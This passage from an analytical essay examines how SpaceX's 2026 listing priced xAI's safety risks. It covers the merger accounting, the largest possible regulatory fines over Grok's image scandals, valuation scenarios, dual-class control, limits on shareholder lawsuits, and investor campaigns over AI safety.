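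Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so the usual accounting rules for acquisitions did not apply. SpaceX recorded xAI's assets at the values already in xAI's books, and the $250 billion price created no new goodwill. At the end of March 2026, SpaceX's total assets, including xAI's, were $102.1 billion, less than half that price.

SpaceX therefore had no $250 billion asset to write down. It could still have had to test older assets for impairment, such as data centres or any goodwill left from Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. But if xAI was worth close to the merger price, its value could have fallen by more than half and still exceeded the book value of everything SpaceX owned. A write-down of the business as a whole was therefore unlikely, though particular assets might have lost value.

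The same accounting left investors with less information. In an ordinary acquisition, SpaceX would have had to show how it divided the price between technology, brands, equipment and goodwill. If the purchase went badly, shareholders would have learned this from later write-downs. They will not see such write-downs of the $250 billion, however badly xAI does.

### The regulator's review and the prospect of lawsuits

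SOC hoped the SEC's correspondence with SpaceX would show whether anyone had asked about impairment. The SEC published it on 13 July, a month after the listing and too late for investors deciding whether to buy at the offer price.

Usvyatsky and McKenna compared the letters with the successive drafts. SEC staff had repeatedly asked why SpaceX did not report monthly active users and other performance measures. They had also commented on shareholders' rights, revenue, tax and equipment lifetimes, and had asked whether the AI segment needed more detailed disclosure, which could help investors separate Grok's results from those of X and the data centre business.

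Usvyatsky and McKenna do not highlight AI safety. The SEC's staff may still have raised it, but they seem to have concentrated on the matters they usually examine in an offering. The SEC does not judge whether a company's products are safe. Its staff can ask SpaceX to describe a risk more clearly, but cannot make xAI hire more testers.

In theory, shareholders can still enforce the disclosure rules in court, but no shareholder lawsuit over the prospectus's AI disclosures appears to have attracted press coverage by early December 2026. Section 11 allows claims for up to three years after an offering, though buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have discovered it. They also need a loss, which the law measures from no higher than the $135 offer price, so a buyer whose shares are still worth at least that much generally has no case.

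SpaceX has made such lawsuits harder to bring. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* describes a "novel and untested framework" that sends shareholder disputes to Texas's Business Court or to arbitration and prohibits class actions. The SEC said in September 2025 that it would no longer hold up an offering because a company required arbitration. Lawyers told Law360 that investors would certainly challenge the arrangement in court and that it could leave SpaceX facing an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

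The ban on class actions may matter more to small investors than the wording of the prospectus. Someone who bought ten shares at $135 and sold them at $100 would lose $350, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover that amount. In a class action, lawyers can combine thousands of such losses into a case worth bringing.

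## How much the risk could be worth in the share price

Fines over Grok would barely change what a SpaceX share is worth. Based on SpaceX's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine under the EU's law on online platforms would be less than 9 cents per share, and the shares sold for $135. The coalition's claim that xAI carried risks that the share price didn't reflect therefore depends on losses that are larger and harder to estimate, such as lost access to markets, departing customers, years of extra spending or a rare disaster.

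### What it means for a risk to be unpriced

A risk is unpriced to the extent that the expected loss exceeds the discount buyers demand for it. For example, if a company has a 10% chance of losing $10 a share, the expected loss is $1 a share. If buyers take only 40 cents off the price, the other 60 cents is unpriced.

Nobody can observe that discount directly, because a share price reflects everything investors expect of a company, good and bad. Valuation models offer some indirect evidence, since they show whether analysts allowed for safety failures. A sharp fall in the share price after a serious failure would also suggest that buyers had underestimated its likelihood or cost. The best evidence would be the incident record that the coalition asked for.

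The right discount can be larger than the expected loss. Investors who own hundreds of companies can mostly ignore uncertainty about a fine on one of them, since good and bad surprises tend to average out. An AI disaster that pulled down share prices across the economy would not average out, and standard finance theory predicts that investors will want an additional discount for that risk. But shareholders can't lose more than they paid, so even a well-informed price leaves out much of the harm to everyone else.

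### Whether investors already knew

Satter and colleagues reported SpaceX's warnings about Grok for Reuters on 23 April, seven weeks before the shares began trading. They also wrote that SpaceX was expected to be worth $1.75 trillion at its listing, and in June it sold its shares at almost exactly that valuation. Buyers had the Reuters report, the prospectus and months of news about the images, and they still ordered enough shares for the banks to use their whole option.

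Many economists would say the share price already reflected the risk. According to the efficient market hypothesis, share prices quickly reflect public information, because anyone who spots an overlooked fact can make money by trading on it. Professional investors could already have found most of the facts in the coalition's letter.

But the coalition argued that investors could not estimate the cost of problems they already knew about, and the Reuters report contained a good example. Satter and colleagues could not establish whether regulators might shut all of SpaceX out of a market or only xAI. A ban on xAI alone would lose the company some Grok subscribers, while a ban on all of SpaceX would also lose it that country's Starlink customers.

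Investors also could not easily tell how well xAI had fixed the problem. It had announced restrictions in January, but NBC News found in April that Grok was still publicly generating sexualised images of actors and pop stars. This suggested that the fix was incomplete, but did not show how much of the problem remained.

The efficient market hypothesis is also at its weakest in a share offering. Before 12 June, sceptics had no public market in which to bet against SpaceX, and the company had set the price itself. Even after the listing, only about 5% of the shares could be traded at first. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when investors disagree and pessimists have trouble betting against a share, the optimists set its price. An analyst quoted in NPR's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) said similarly of SpaceX that a small supply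 of shares can push up demand for a while.

This partly supports the coalition's argument. If optimists set the price, they probably gave too little weight to every danger, including rocket explosions and falling demand for computing. That doesn't suggest they overlooked AI safety in particular.

### The largest possible fines

SpaceX warned in the prospectus that fines "increasingly may be calculated based on global revenue". The table applies the legal maximums to SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.674 billion, assuming regulators count all of it. For simplicity, it divides each fine among 13 billion shares.

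| Law | Maximum fine | Amount | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 4% of revenue | $0.75 billion | 5.7 cents |
| EU platform law (Digital Services Act) | 6% of revenue | $1.12 billion | 8.6 cents |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of revenue | $1.31 billion | 10.1 cents |
| EU AI Act, duties of general-purpose model developers | 3% of revenue | $0.56 billion | 4.3 cents |
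| UK Online Safety Act | 10% of revenue | $1.87 billion | 14.4 cents |
| California's frontier AI law | $1 million per violation | $1 million | under 0.01 cents |
| New York's frontier AI law | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | up to $3 million | under 0.03 cents |

Even if SpaceX received the maximum fine under the GDPR, the Digital Services Act, the Online Safety Act and the AI Act's ban on certain practices in the same year, it would owe about $5 billion, which is 39 cents a share, or 0.3% of the offer price. Penalties under the state AI laws are much smaller. California would have to impose its maximum penalty 130 times to cost shareholders one cent a share.

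The merger raised the maximum possible fine. The AI segment's revenue in 2025 was about $3.2 billion, and 6% of that is $192 million. Now that SpaceX owns xAI, regulators may be able to count rocket and Starlink revenue too, which would make the maximum almost six times as large. The EU's highest court has held that data protection fines can reflect the revenue of a whole corporate group.

The maximum fine is also rising with SpaceX's sales. EU law generally uses revenue from the year before the decision, so a fine in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026. Gerut reported third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, after $7.8 billion in the second quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, revenue for the last nine months of 2026 will be about $37 billion. The maximum under the Digital Services Act would then be at least $2.2 billion, or 17 cents a share.

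A company that ignores an order can owe more, because the Digital Services Act allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue. For SpaceX in 2025, the maximum would have been about $2.6 million a day. A full year at that rate would cost around $0.9 billion, still only 7 cents a share.

### What regulators have imposed so far

Regulators have usually imposed fines far below the maximum. In late 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million ($137 million), or about 1 cent per SpaceX share, in its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the investigation took two years and that one violation was X's use of blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive.

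In July the EU accepted the remedies X proposed to comply, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is also contesting the fine, and in September the US Justice Department backed its request for an EU court to annul the decision.

The Commission's separate investigation of Grok was still undecided on 3 December, more than ten months after it opened. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, made a good case that X had broken the law. Very large platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, and none of X's three published reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argued that Grok is either part of X or connected to it closely enough that X should have assessed its risks.

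She also described intense American pressure on the EU to enforce the law less strictly. An investor therefore has reason to expect a finding against X, but less reason to expect a fine near 6%.

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, took effect the same week. It cannot apply to the images Grok produced in January, but it could mean larger fines if Grok produces such images again, because the AI Act's highest fines are for banned practices.

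Other technology companies have paid much larger fines than X without lasting damage. Ireland's data protection regulator, which is now investigating Grok, fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, a record under the GDPR but only about 1% of Meta's revenue the year before. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9% of its annual revenue, and the shares rose on the day the news broke. Facebook had told investors to expect a fine of up to that size, so the share price already reflected the risk.

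Private lawsuits are less predictable, because damages can grow with the number of victims and have no limit tied to revenue. US federal law lets victims of certain child sexual abuse offences claim $150,000 each without proving the size of their loss. If each of the 23,000 images that appeared to show children depicted a different real child, and every child sued under that law and won, SpaceX would owe $3.45 billion, or 27 cents a share. Many of those claims would fail or never reach court, but the total is three times the maximum fine under the Digital Services Act.

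Plaintiffs have made other accusations, including that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. The $354 million litigation reserve that MLex reported in August comes to less than 3 cents a share.

### An illustration of losses that would matter

To see how large a loss would have to be, suppose for simplicity that SpaceX has 13 billion shares worth $135 each, or about $1.75 trillion in total. The actual count was 13.16 billion after the offering, including the extra shares that the banks bought, and has since risen to roughly 13.6 billion, mainly because SpaceX paid for Cursor with $60 billion of new shares. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

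Suppose the coalition was right, and properly accounting for xAI's safety risks would have lowered the share price by 1%. That is $17.5 billion in total, or $1.35 a share. The table shows how likely various losses would have to be to justify that discount. The values for the AI business come from the February merger and from the analyst Snyder, who rated SpaceX's shares a sell but still valued xAI at about $877 billion, according to Benzinga.

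| Event | Loss | Per share | Chance needed for a 1% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine under the Digital Services Act | $1.12 billion | $0.09 | Impossible, even if certain |
| The four maximum European and British fines together | $5 billion | $0.39 | Impossible, even if certain |
| A bill as large as BP's for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill | $65 billion | $5 | 27% |
| Loss of the AI business at its merger value | $250 billion | $19 | 7% |
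| Loss of the AI business at Snyder's value | $877 billion | $67 | 2% |
| Loss of the whole company | $1.75 trillion | $135 | 1% |

These chances cover the whole future, not a single year. A 7% chance spread over ten years is about 0.7% a year.

A 7% chance of losing the entire AI business because of safety failures seems high for a company that can restrict Grok, replace its managers or pay a settlement. Most scandals would also leave its data centres intact, and SpaceX could keep renting them to others. But even if shareholders didn't lose the whole business, several smaller losses could add up to 1%, and most of them would cost more than a fine.

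A permanent European ban on Grok and X would cost $8 billion, or 62 cents a share, if Europe provided a quarter of the AI segment's 2025 revenue, or $0.8 billion, and investors valued that business at ten times revenue. That is about seven times the maximum fine under the Digital Services Act. At the 30 times revenue that Snyder used for xAI, the loss would be $1.85 a share. If the ban also covered Starlink, which Snyder valued at $159 billion, losing a quarter of that business would cost another $3 a share.

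Permanent bans are unlikely, however, because a company can usually get back into a market by complying. Brazil blocked X in 2024 after the company disobeyed a judge's order, and lifted the block once X complied. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok within weeks. The greater danger is that Musk might refuse to comply for a long time. Satter and colleagues reported in April that he had ignored a French summons to answer prosecutors' questions about X.

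**Lost customers.** Anthropic's payments of $15 billion a year are worth $1.15 a share for each year the contract lasts. An offensive post by Grok gives a customer renting chips little reason to leave, since the customer runs its own models on them. It might leave if xAI's poor security exposed those models, or if its staff and investors objected to paying a company with xAI's record.

**The cost of catching up.** Unlike a fine, safety spending recurs every year. If xAI had to spend an extra $1 billion a year indefinitely, and investors discounted future costs at 10% a year, the present value of that spending would be $10 billion, or 77 cents a share. Salaries probably wouldn't reach $1 billion a year, but delayed models and lost computing time might. Fewer lawsuits and bans would offset some of the cost.

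**A rare disaster.** BP put the total cost of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill at about $65 billion, one of the largest bills a company has ever paid for an accident. A bill that size would be less than 4% of SpaceX's value, so investors would need to see more than a one-in-four chance of it to justify a 1% discount on that basis alone. The argument is stronger for events that would threaten the whole company, such as Grok helping someone carry out a mass killing and governments responding by cancelling launch contracts and Starlink licences. For a 1% discount, investors would then need to see about a 1% chance of losing everything. Some AI safety researchers would put the chance of a comparable AI catastrophe higher than that, though not necessarily one caused by xAI.

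The coalition can therefore plausibly argue for a discount of around 1% of the share price, but only with assumptions about rare events and lost business that nobody can check well. A 10% discount would be much harder to defend because, at the merger valuation, it would require a 70% chance of losing the AI business completely.

### How analysts treated the AI business

Professional valuations of SpaceX differ so much that a 1% discount would be hard to notice. Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, valued the shares at $63 just before the listing, less than half the offer price. They built three scenarios for the AI business:

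- In "Moonshot", with a 7% chance, data centres in orbit succeed on a huge scale and the AI business is worth $1.37 trillion.
- In "MVP", with a 50% chance, orbital data centres work on a smaller scale and the business is worth $284 billion.
- In "No Go", with a 43% chance, they fail after SpaceX has spent tens of billions, and the business reduces SpaceX's value by $82 billion.

The weighted average is $203 billion, fairly close to the price SpaceX paid for xAI. To justify $135 a share, an investor would have to put the chance of Moonshot at 77% and rule out No Go.

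These scenarios differ in engineering and demand, not in safety. Morningstar warned that the AI business "poses a material threat of value destruction", as quoted in City AM's *Space X bumps back to earth as analysts slash value*, but its reasons were unclear economics and strong competition from OpenAI and Anthropic. Morgan Stanley was far more optimistic, with a target of $300 a share and a range from $75 to $600. Interactive Investor's *SpaceX* reports that the bank chose a wide range because of risks in execution, funding and technology.

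The coalition could cite this as evidence that analysts had neglected safety. But an analyst may leave a risk out of a model because it looks too small to change the result, and a fine of 9 cents a share is too small to matter next to a range of $525. An analyst may also lack the data to include it, which was the coalition's complaint.

Morningstar's figures suggest a better way to include safety in the valuation than adding up fines. According to *Why We Think the SpaceX IPO Is Overvalued*, the Moonshot scenario would add $108 a share if it were certain, while No Go would subtract $6.20. If safety problems moved one percentage point of probability from Moonshot to No Go, each share would lose about $1.14, which is 13 times the maximum fine per share under the Digital Services Act.

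Safety problems could have that effect if they made governments slower to license SpaceX's satellites or large customers reluctant to depend on the company. The connection is fairly weak, though, because Moonshot depends much more on cheap launches and demand for computing than on Grok's reputation.

### How the shares have traded

SpaceX shares closed at about $161 on their first day, 19% above the offer price, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut* (2026). They passed $225 the following week but had lost roughly half their peak value by early August. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026) gives closing prices of $150.86 on 30 September and $134.72 on 30 October. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) gives a trading price of $127.44 on 27 November,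 which is almost 6% below the offer price.

Neither that nor the jump in June shows whether the coalition was right, because several events unrelated to safety moved the price or could have. On 4 August the shares rose 9.4% to $125.33 as investors waited for SpaceX's first quarterly results, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). They then fell more than 8% in late trading, after SpaceX reported spending billions more on equipment than analysts expected.

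Two days later, some insiders became free to sell. Condon (2026) reported that this released more than 900 million shares, more than doubling the number available to trade. A large increase in supply can lower a share price even when nothing about the business has changed. In October, clients of Goldman Sachs were selling AI shares in general, and SpaceX announced a $40 billion lease of chips and related equipment. EconoTimes did not find a proven cause for that month's fall.

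Grok's worst scandals can't be used to estimate how safety risks affect SpaceX's share price, because they all happened before the shares were publicly traded. News since then has been less dramatic. The Guardian reported the lawsuit over Grok's training data on 3 September, and the shares still ended that month about 20% higher than their 4 August close. Investors may have thought the lawsuit unimportant, or good news about computing contracts may have outweighed it, and monthly prices are not detailed enough to tell which.

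Economists try to separate such causes with an event study. They compare how a company's share price moved on the day of surprising news with how the share prices of similar companies moved, and treat the difference as the effect of the news. The method works well for large surprises but poorly for small ones, especially when the share is as volatile as SpaceX's. On 13 October, SpaceX's share price was down $6.65 by early afternoon, according to Google Finance. That is 77 times what the maximum fine under the Digital Services Act would cost per share.

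If the unexplained part of SpaceX's daily share price movements is typically about 4%, researchers would need to average more than 15,000 similar events to reliably detect the effect of that fine, and about 64 to detect an effect of 1%.

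## Whether shareholders can make an AI company safer

SpaceX's public shareholders have very little power to make xAI safer. Elon Musk controls the votes, SpaceX has made lawsuits difficult, and investors who sell in protest can't be sure Musk will know why. Shareholders in an ordinary company have more influence, but even they have a financial reason to prevent harm only if it would eventually cost them money.

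The corporate law professor Ann Lipton writes in *No Votes, No Sales, No Suits*, on Business Law Prof Blog, that shareholders traditionally have the power to vote, sell or sue. Large funds can also question managers in private. Managers usually listen, because a fund that dislikes their answers can use one of those powers.

### A lower share price

A company with a lower share price raises less money when it sells new shares. If buyers had paid 1% less in SpaceX's $75 billion offering, the company would have received $750 million less. That is about two days of the capital spending it planned for the fourth quarter of 2026.

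Musk's own wealth gives him a much stronger incentive. In her letter to the SEC, Warren (2026) quoted an estimate that his vested shares could be worth about $700 billion. A 1% fall would cost him $7 billion on paper, enough to employ a hundred safety specialists for 70 years at $1 million a year each. If he believed better safety work would raise the share price by 1%, he would have a strong financial reason to pay for it.

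He would first have to know that safety concerns were lowering the share price. SpaceX's shares move so much for other reasons that no one could detect a 1% safety discount by watching them, so investors would have to tell him.

Index funds copy a list of companies, such as the Nasdaq-100, and buy the shares at the market price, so they can't refuse to buy SpaceX shares, or sell them, in protest at xAI's safety record. Warren cited analysts who expected funds tracking three major indexes to buy $15 billion to $30 billion of SpaceX shares in the months after SpaceX joined those indexes.

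### Votes

Shareholder votes can change a company's direction. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board because large funds supported its candidates.

SpaceX's other shareholders could not force safety changes by vote without Musk's support. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each, while Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which have ten. He was expected to have about 82.4% of the votes after the offering, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined by more than four to one.

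SpaceX gave the Class B holders further powers:

- They elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, for as long as a single Class B share exists. On a board of nine, that is five seats.
- Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman.
- Their extra votes have no expiry date, though a Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it.

Shareholders can use a vote to embarrass managers even if they expect to lose it. A proposal for a yearly safety report might win most of the votes that Musk doesn't control, which he might find hard to ignore. Under thresholds that the SEC set in 2020, a shareholder who has held $25,000 of shares for a year can put a proposal forward at most American companies.

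At SpaceX, a shareholder or group needs 3% of the voting shares, or roughly 395 million shares worth about $53 billion at the offer price. That equals 62% of the shares SpaceX sold in the offering. The shareholder or group must have held its 3% for six months before the meeting, so nobody who relied on shares bought in June could have qualified before mid-December. It must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so it would have to ask Musk for his support.

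### Lawsuits

Shareholders have used the courts to make a company take safety more seriously. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, New York State's pension fund and a Colorado fund for police and firefighters sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. A Delaware judge allowed the main claim to proceed in 2021. The case settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with safety experience.

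That was a derivative lawsuit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. SpaceX requires anyone bringing one to hold 3% of its shares, as a 2025 Texas law allows. A federal court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company. The plaintiffs would also have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Directors who never asked about xAI's safety testing might not have done any of those things.

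Investors who say that SpaceX misled them face other obstacles, and could spend years establishing where to sue. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) explains that they must first use the Texas Business Court, although Fortune (2026) described a system in which all shareholder claims must go to arbitration. If another court makes a final decision not to send a case to the Business Court, it goes to private arbitration. If a court rules out arbitration too, the case goes to a federal court in Houston, or failing that to the state courts of Harris County.

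Lawyers disagree about how this will work for claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the main law against securities fraud, because Congress decided that only federal courts can hear them. SpaceX maintains that the Business Court can hear them anyway. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* presents the clause as a route into arbitration designed to look like an ordinary choice of court. SpaceX bars class actions and juries at every stage, as far as the law allows.

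Anyone who has bought SpaceX shares on the exchange since early August will also struggle to sue over the prospectus under Section 11. The Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that plaintiffs must show that their own shares came from the offering in question. That becomes almost impossible once insiders start selling older shares on the same exchange, because nobody can tell the shares apart. Most companies make insiders wait 180 days to sell, but SpaceX let some of them start in early August, less than two months after the listing.

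### What the shareholder groups and Senator Warren asked for

Pension officials had objected to most of these terms before SpaceX published its prospectus. Two later letters, both dated 9 June, addressed many of the same terms.

| Who wrote | Main requests | AI safety | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City and State comptrollers and CalPERS, 13 May | One vote per share, or an end to extra votes within seven years; a mostly independent board; no forced arbitration; no 3% rule for derivative lawsuits; independent approval of deals with Musk's other companies | Not mentioned | SpaceX kept the unequal votes, the arbitration clause and the 3% rule |
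| Council of Institutional Investors, 9 June | Similar voting rights; a substantially independent board; no forced arbitration or ban on class actions; no 3% rules | Not mentioned | SpaceX listed three days later without giving way on these points |
| Senator Warren, 9 June | A delay; fuller disclosure on valuation and governance; an inquiry into index funds; no forced arbitration | Not mentioned | The SEC cleared the offering two days later |

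The pension officials had the most direct interest. CalPERS manages pensions for California's public employees, and the three signatories together oversee more than $1 trillion. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, explained that their funds follow broad stock indexes and would therefore own SpaceX whether or not they liked its terms. These funds mostly lack the option usually suggested to investors who object to a company's shareholder rights, which is not to buy the shares.

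They also gave reasons to want protection from Musk in particular. In 2018 the SEC charged him with securities fraud over a tweet about taking Tesla private, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million. In March 2026 a jury found him liable for defrauding Twitter's shareholders, a verdict he is trying to overturn. SpaceX had bought xAI from him without the independent review that public companies normally give such deals, and he could later arrange more deals between his companies.

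The Council of Institutional Investors, whose member funds manage about $5.2 trillion, also made an argument about performance in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). It accepted that founder-led companies can create a great deal of value, but argued that independent directors who answer to shareholders are better at correcting mistakes. The Council mistakenly wrote that Musk's share of the votes would rise to 88.4%, when SpaceX's filing put it at 82.4%.

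Warren wrote about people who save through index funds and would own SpaceX without having chosen it. She objected that index companies had changed their rules to admit it sooner. Nasdaq cut the usual wait for the Nasdaq-100 from three months to 15 trading days, according to Asia Times. In a further letter on 11 June, she asked index providers about the process behind such changes (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

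Critics of the index changes had already succeeded once. S&P Dow Jones Indices considered relaxing its rules for very large companies, but announced on 4 June that it would keep them. SpaceX therefore can't join the S&P 500 until it has traded for 12 months and met the index's profit test.

The pension officials mentioned xAI only in connection with the merger and Musk's other companies. Warren questioned xAI's valuation and the departure of its co-founders, and the Council did not mention xAI at all. But their requests could still have helped with safety. An independent director could have asked to see xAI's incident record, and funds that sued Boeing's directors could have threatened to sue SpaceX's directors too. Both lead plaintiffs in the Boeing case signed the Council's letter.

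The pension officials and the Council each asked for a meeting. Funds have kept raising the same concerns since the listing. In August, Musk was still both chief executive and chairman, and Fortune (2026) reported that Norway's $2.3 trillion sovereign wealth fund was among the critics of one person holding both jobs.

### The defence of founder control

Many investors saw Musk's control as a reason to buy. ProMarket quotes one who told CNBC that it was "hard to bet against Elon Musk in whatever he does". SpaceX spent years developing reusable rockets and blew up several, and impatient shareholders might have stopped the work.

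Amuse on X's *Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document* argues that Musk should control the company because he bears the consequences of bad decisions, while activist hedge funds and plaintiffs' lawyers bear none. This exaggerates, since other shareholders own more than half the company, but Musk has far more money at stake than anyone else.

Chatman (2026), in *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance*, gives the best legal defence of SpaceX's terms. American securities law generally requires companies to tell investors about unfavourable terms and then lets investors decide whether to accept them. Texas law permits SpaceX's terms, SpaceX disclosed them, and buyers could demand a lower price. Chatman acknowledges that this approach works badly for index funds. She thinks regulators who consider some terms unacceptable should say so and ban them.

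Founder control could make an AI company safer. Most shareholders want profits, and a chief executive they can fire may be afraid to delay a model for more testing. Musk could delay Grok for a year and keep his job. Giving SpaceX's shareholders more power would therefore improve safety only if they cared about it more than he does, and those who bought shares in June gave little sign that they did.

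The weakness of this defence is that it depends on Musk's judgement staying good. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) point out in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* that Musk, who is 54, could still be in charge at 84, and that his heirs or trustees could then inherit control. SpaceX has not disclosed who they are. Musk can also spend as much time as he likes on his other companies, as he did when he bought Twitter while running Tesla.

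Bebchuk and Kastiel also warn that Musk could sell most of his shares and keep control. According to a figure quoted in Warren's letter, he holds 93.6% of the Class B stock, which leaves roughly 380 million Class B shares in other hands. The shares he sells generally become Class A, so he would need only slightly more than 380 million Class B shares, about 3% of the company, to keep a Class B majority and the power to choose most of the board. He agreed not to sell for 366 days after the offering. If he sells most of his shares after that, the argument that he bears the consequences could become much weaker.

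### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

Even with full information and equal votes, shareholders would have too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, because they can't lose more than they invested.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cause $10 trillion of damage amounts to an expected damage of $10 billion. SpaceX's shareholders could lose at most the company's value, about $1.75 trillion at the offer price, so their expected loss is $1.75 billion. If xAI could remove the danger by spending $5 billion, the public would gain twice what the work cost, but shareholders would lose money by approving it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, because no court can collect more than the wrongdoer has.

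Smaller harms can also fall on outsiders. xAI chose to power its data centres with fossil fuels so that it could expand faster, and Sulaeman (2026) argues in *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision* that this harms communities, water supplies and the atmosphere. His main concern is the combination of these harms with a share structure that gives public investors very little control.

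Governments can make a company pay for such harm through fines, taxes and liability, and the coalition's financial argument depended on their doing so. If regulators impose only small fines, a well-informed investor will discount the company's shares only slightly, however many people were hurt. If shareholders sued over the fall in SpaceX's share price and won a settlement, someone whose photograph Grok had sexualised would get none of it.

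### Funds that own a share of everything

Pension and index funds have a reason to care about the harm a company does to others, because they also own shares in many of the businesses that would be harmed. James Hawley and Andrew Williams popularised the term "universal owner" for such investors in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000).

In the example above, suppose that $4 trillion of the $10 trillion in damage would fall on other listed companies, and that a fund owns 1% of SpaceX and 1% of each of those companies. Its share of the $5 billion safety bill is $50 million. Its share of the expected loss is $17.5 million through SpaceX and $40 million through the other companies, or $57.5 million in total. The fund should therefore want xAI to do the safety work, even though someone who owned only SpaceX shares would not.

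This answers part of the objection well, but the other $4.25 trillion of damage falls on people and property outside the stock market, and the fund has no financial reason to count it. A fund that owns everything also owns the chipmakers and data centre companies that profit when AI developers race each other. Each fund also pays the full cost of investigating xAI but shares the benefit with every other fund, so all are tempted to leave the work to others.

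The pension officials were well placed to make this argument in May. They called SpaceX an "unavoidable holding" and wrote about the long-term health of the markets. They used this to ask for better voting and legal rights, but did not ask whether xAI's models could damage the rest of their investments.

### After the coalition's letter

Neither SpaceX nor any large investor is publicly known to have acted on the coalition's letter by early December. xAI issued a new safety framework at the end of June and a detailed model card in August, but California law and the EU's code of practice are likelier explanations than the letter. Investors bought every share on offer. SOC Investment Group did complain to the SEC about missing information on xAI, but mainly about its staff and the value of its assets.

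Other campaigners have tried to reach SpaceX's investors. *Investor Brief SpaceX*, from the charity Oxfam America, raises the issues of Musk's control of the company, its political connections and the treatment of workers and shareholders.

Guidelight's planned safety benchmarks and company assessments might be more useful to large funds than another letter. A fund that holds shares in thousands of companies can't judge xAI's virology tests for itself, but it could ask every AI developer in its portfolio to meet the same published standard.

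The next big campaign of this kind was about Anthropic, which was preparing its own share offering. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause development on its own if necessary. The Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

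Both campaigns used a share offering to draw attention to safety. The coalition's four small groups made a financial case to investors. They gave xAI some credit for its progress and made specific requests, which give a company something definite to do. The Center gathered famous people, including Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker, behind a blunt moral judgement, an approach that attracts more attention than the coalition's.

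The two documents also used different standards. The coalition compared xAI with its competitors and found it worse. The signers of the other document were in effect saying that even the best company was not good enough, since Anthropic had the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. An investor who read both could reasonably conclude that neither company was safe, though Anthropic was safer than xAI.

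Competitors' influence is a possible concern with both groups. Guidelight's founders used to work at OpenAI, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI. Investors should check both groups' claims against other evidence, though these ties don't make either group wrong.

### Whether a stock market listing brings accountability

In a June essay that Asia Times republished from The Conversation, the finance lecturer Marta Khomyn was cautiously hopeful about SpaceX's listing. She argued that public companies have to disclose more about AI risks than private ones, because investors can sue if the companies mislead them. Bank of America, for example, paid $2.43 billion to settle a lawsuit over its purchase of Merrill Lynch. She also suggested that investors might press for safety out of their "own desire to survive AI".

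Khomyn recognised that this protects the public only indirectly, and that slow or diffuse harms may never affect a company's earnings. But she was too optimistic about lawsuits when she wrote that investors can sue a company that fails to disclose a risk that later materialises. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main antifraud rule for statements to investors; the omission must make something the company did say misleading. Investors must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and at SpaceX they would probably have to do so individually.

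Barmann (2026), in *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put off the company's share offering in September. "Given everything happening with safety," Altman said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He may also have had commercial reasons. If safety was the real reason, this decision by management is the clearest recent case of safety affecting an AI company's share offering.

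Barmann expected Anthropic to pause its offering too, but the company filed publicly in October. Lipton had predicted that both companies would keep control away from ordinary shareholders, and Anthropic has. Fortune reported that a trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of Anthropic's board, and that the company's seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Unlike Musk, the trustees could put safety ahead of profit without risking their own money. But Anthropic's public shareholders will have almost as little say as SpaceX's.

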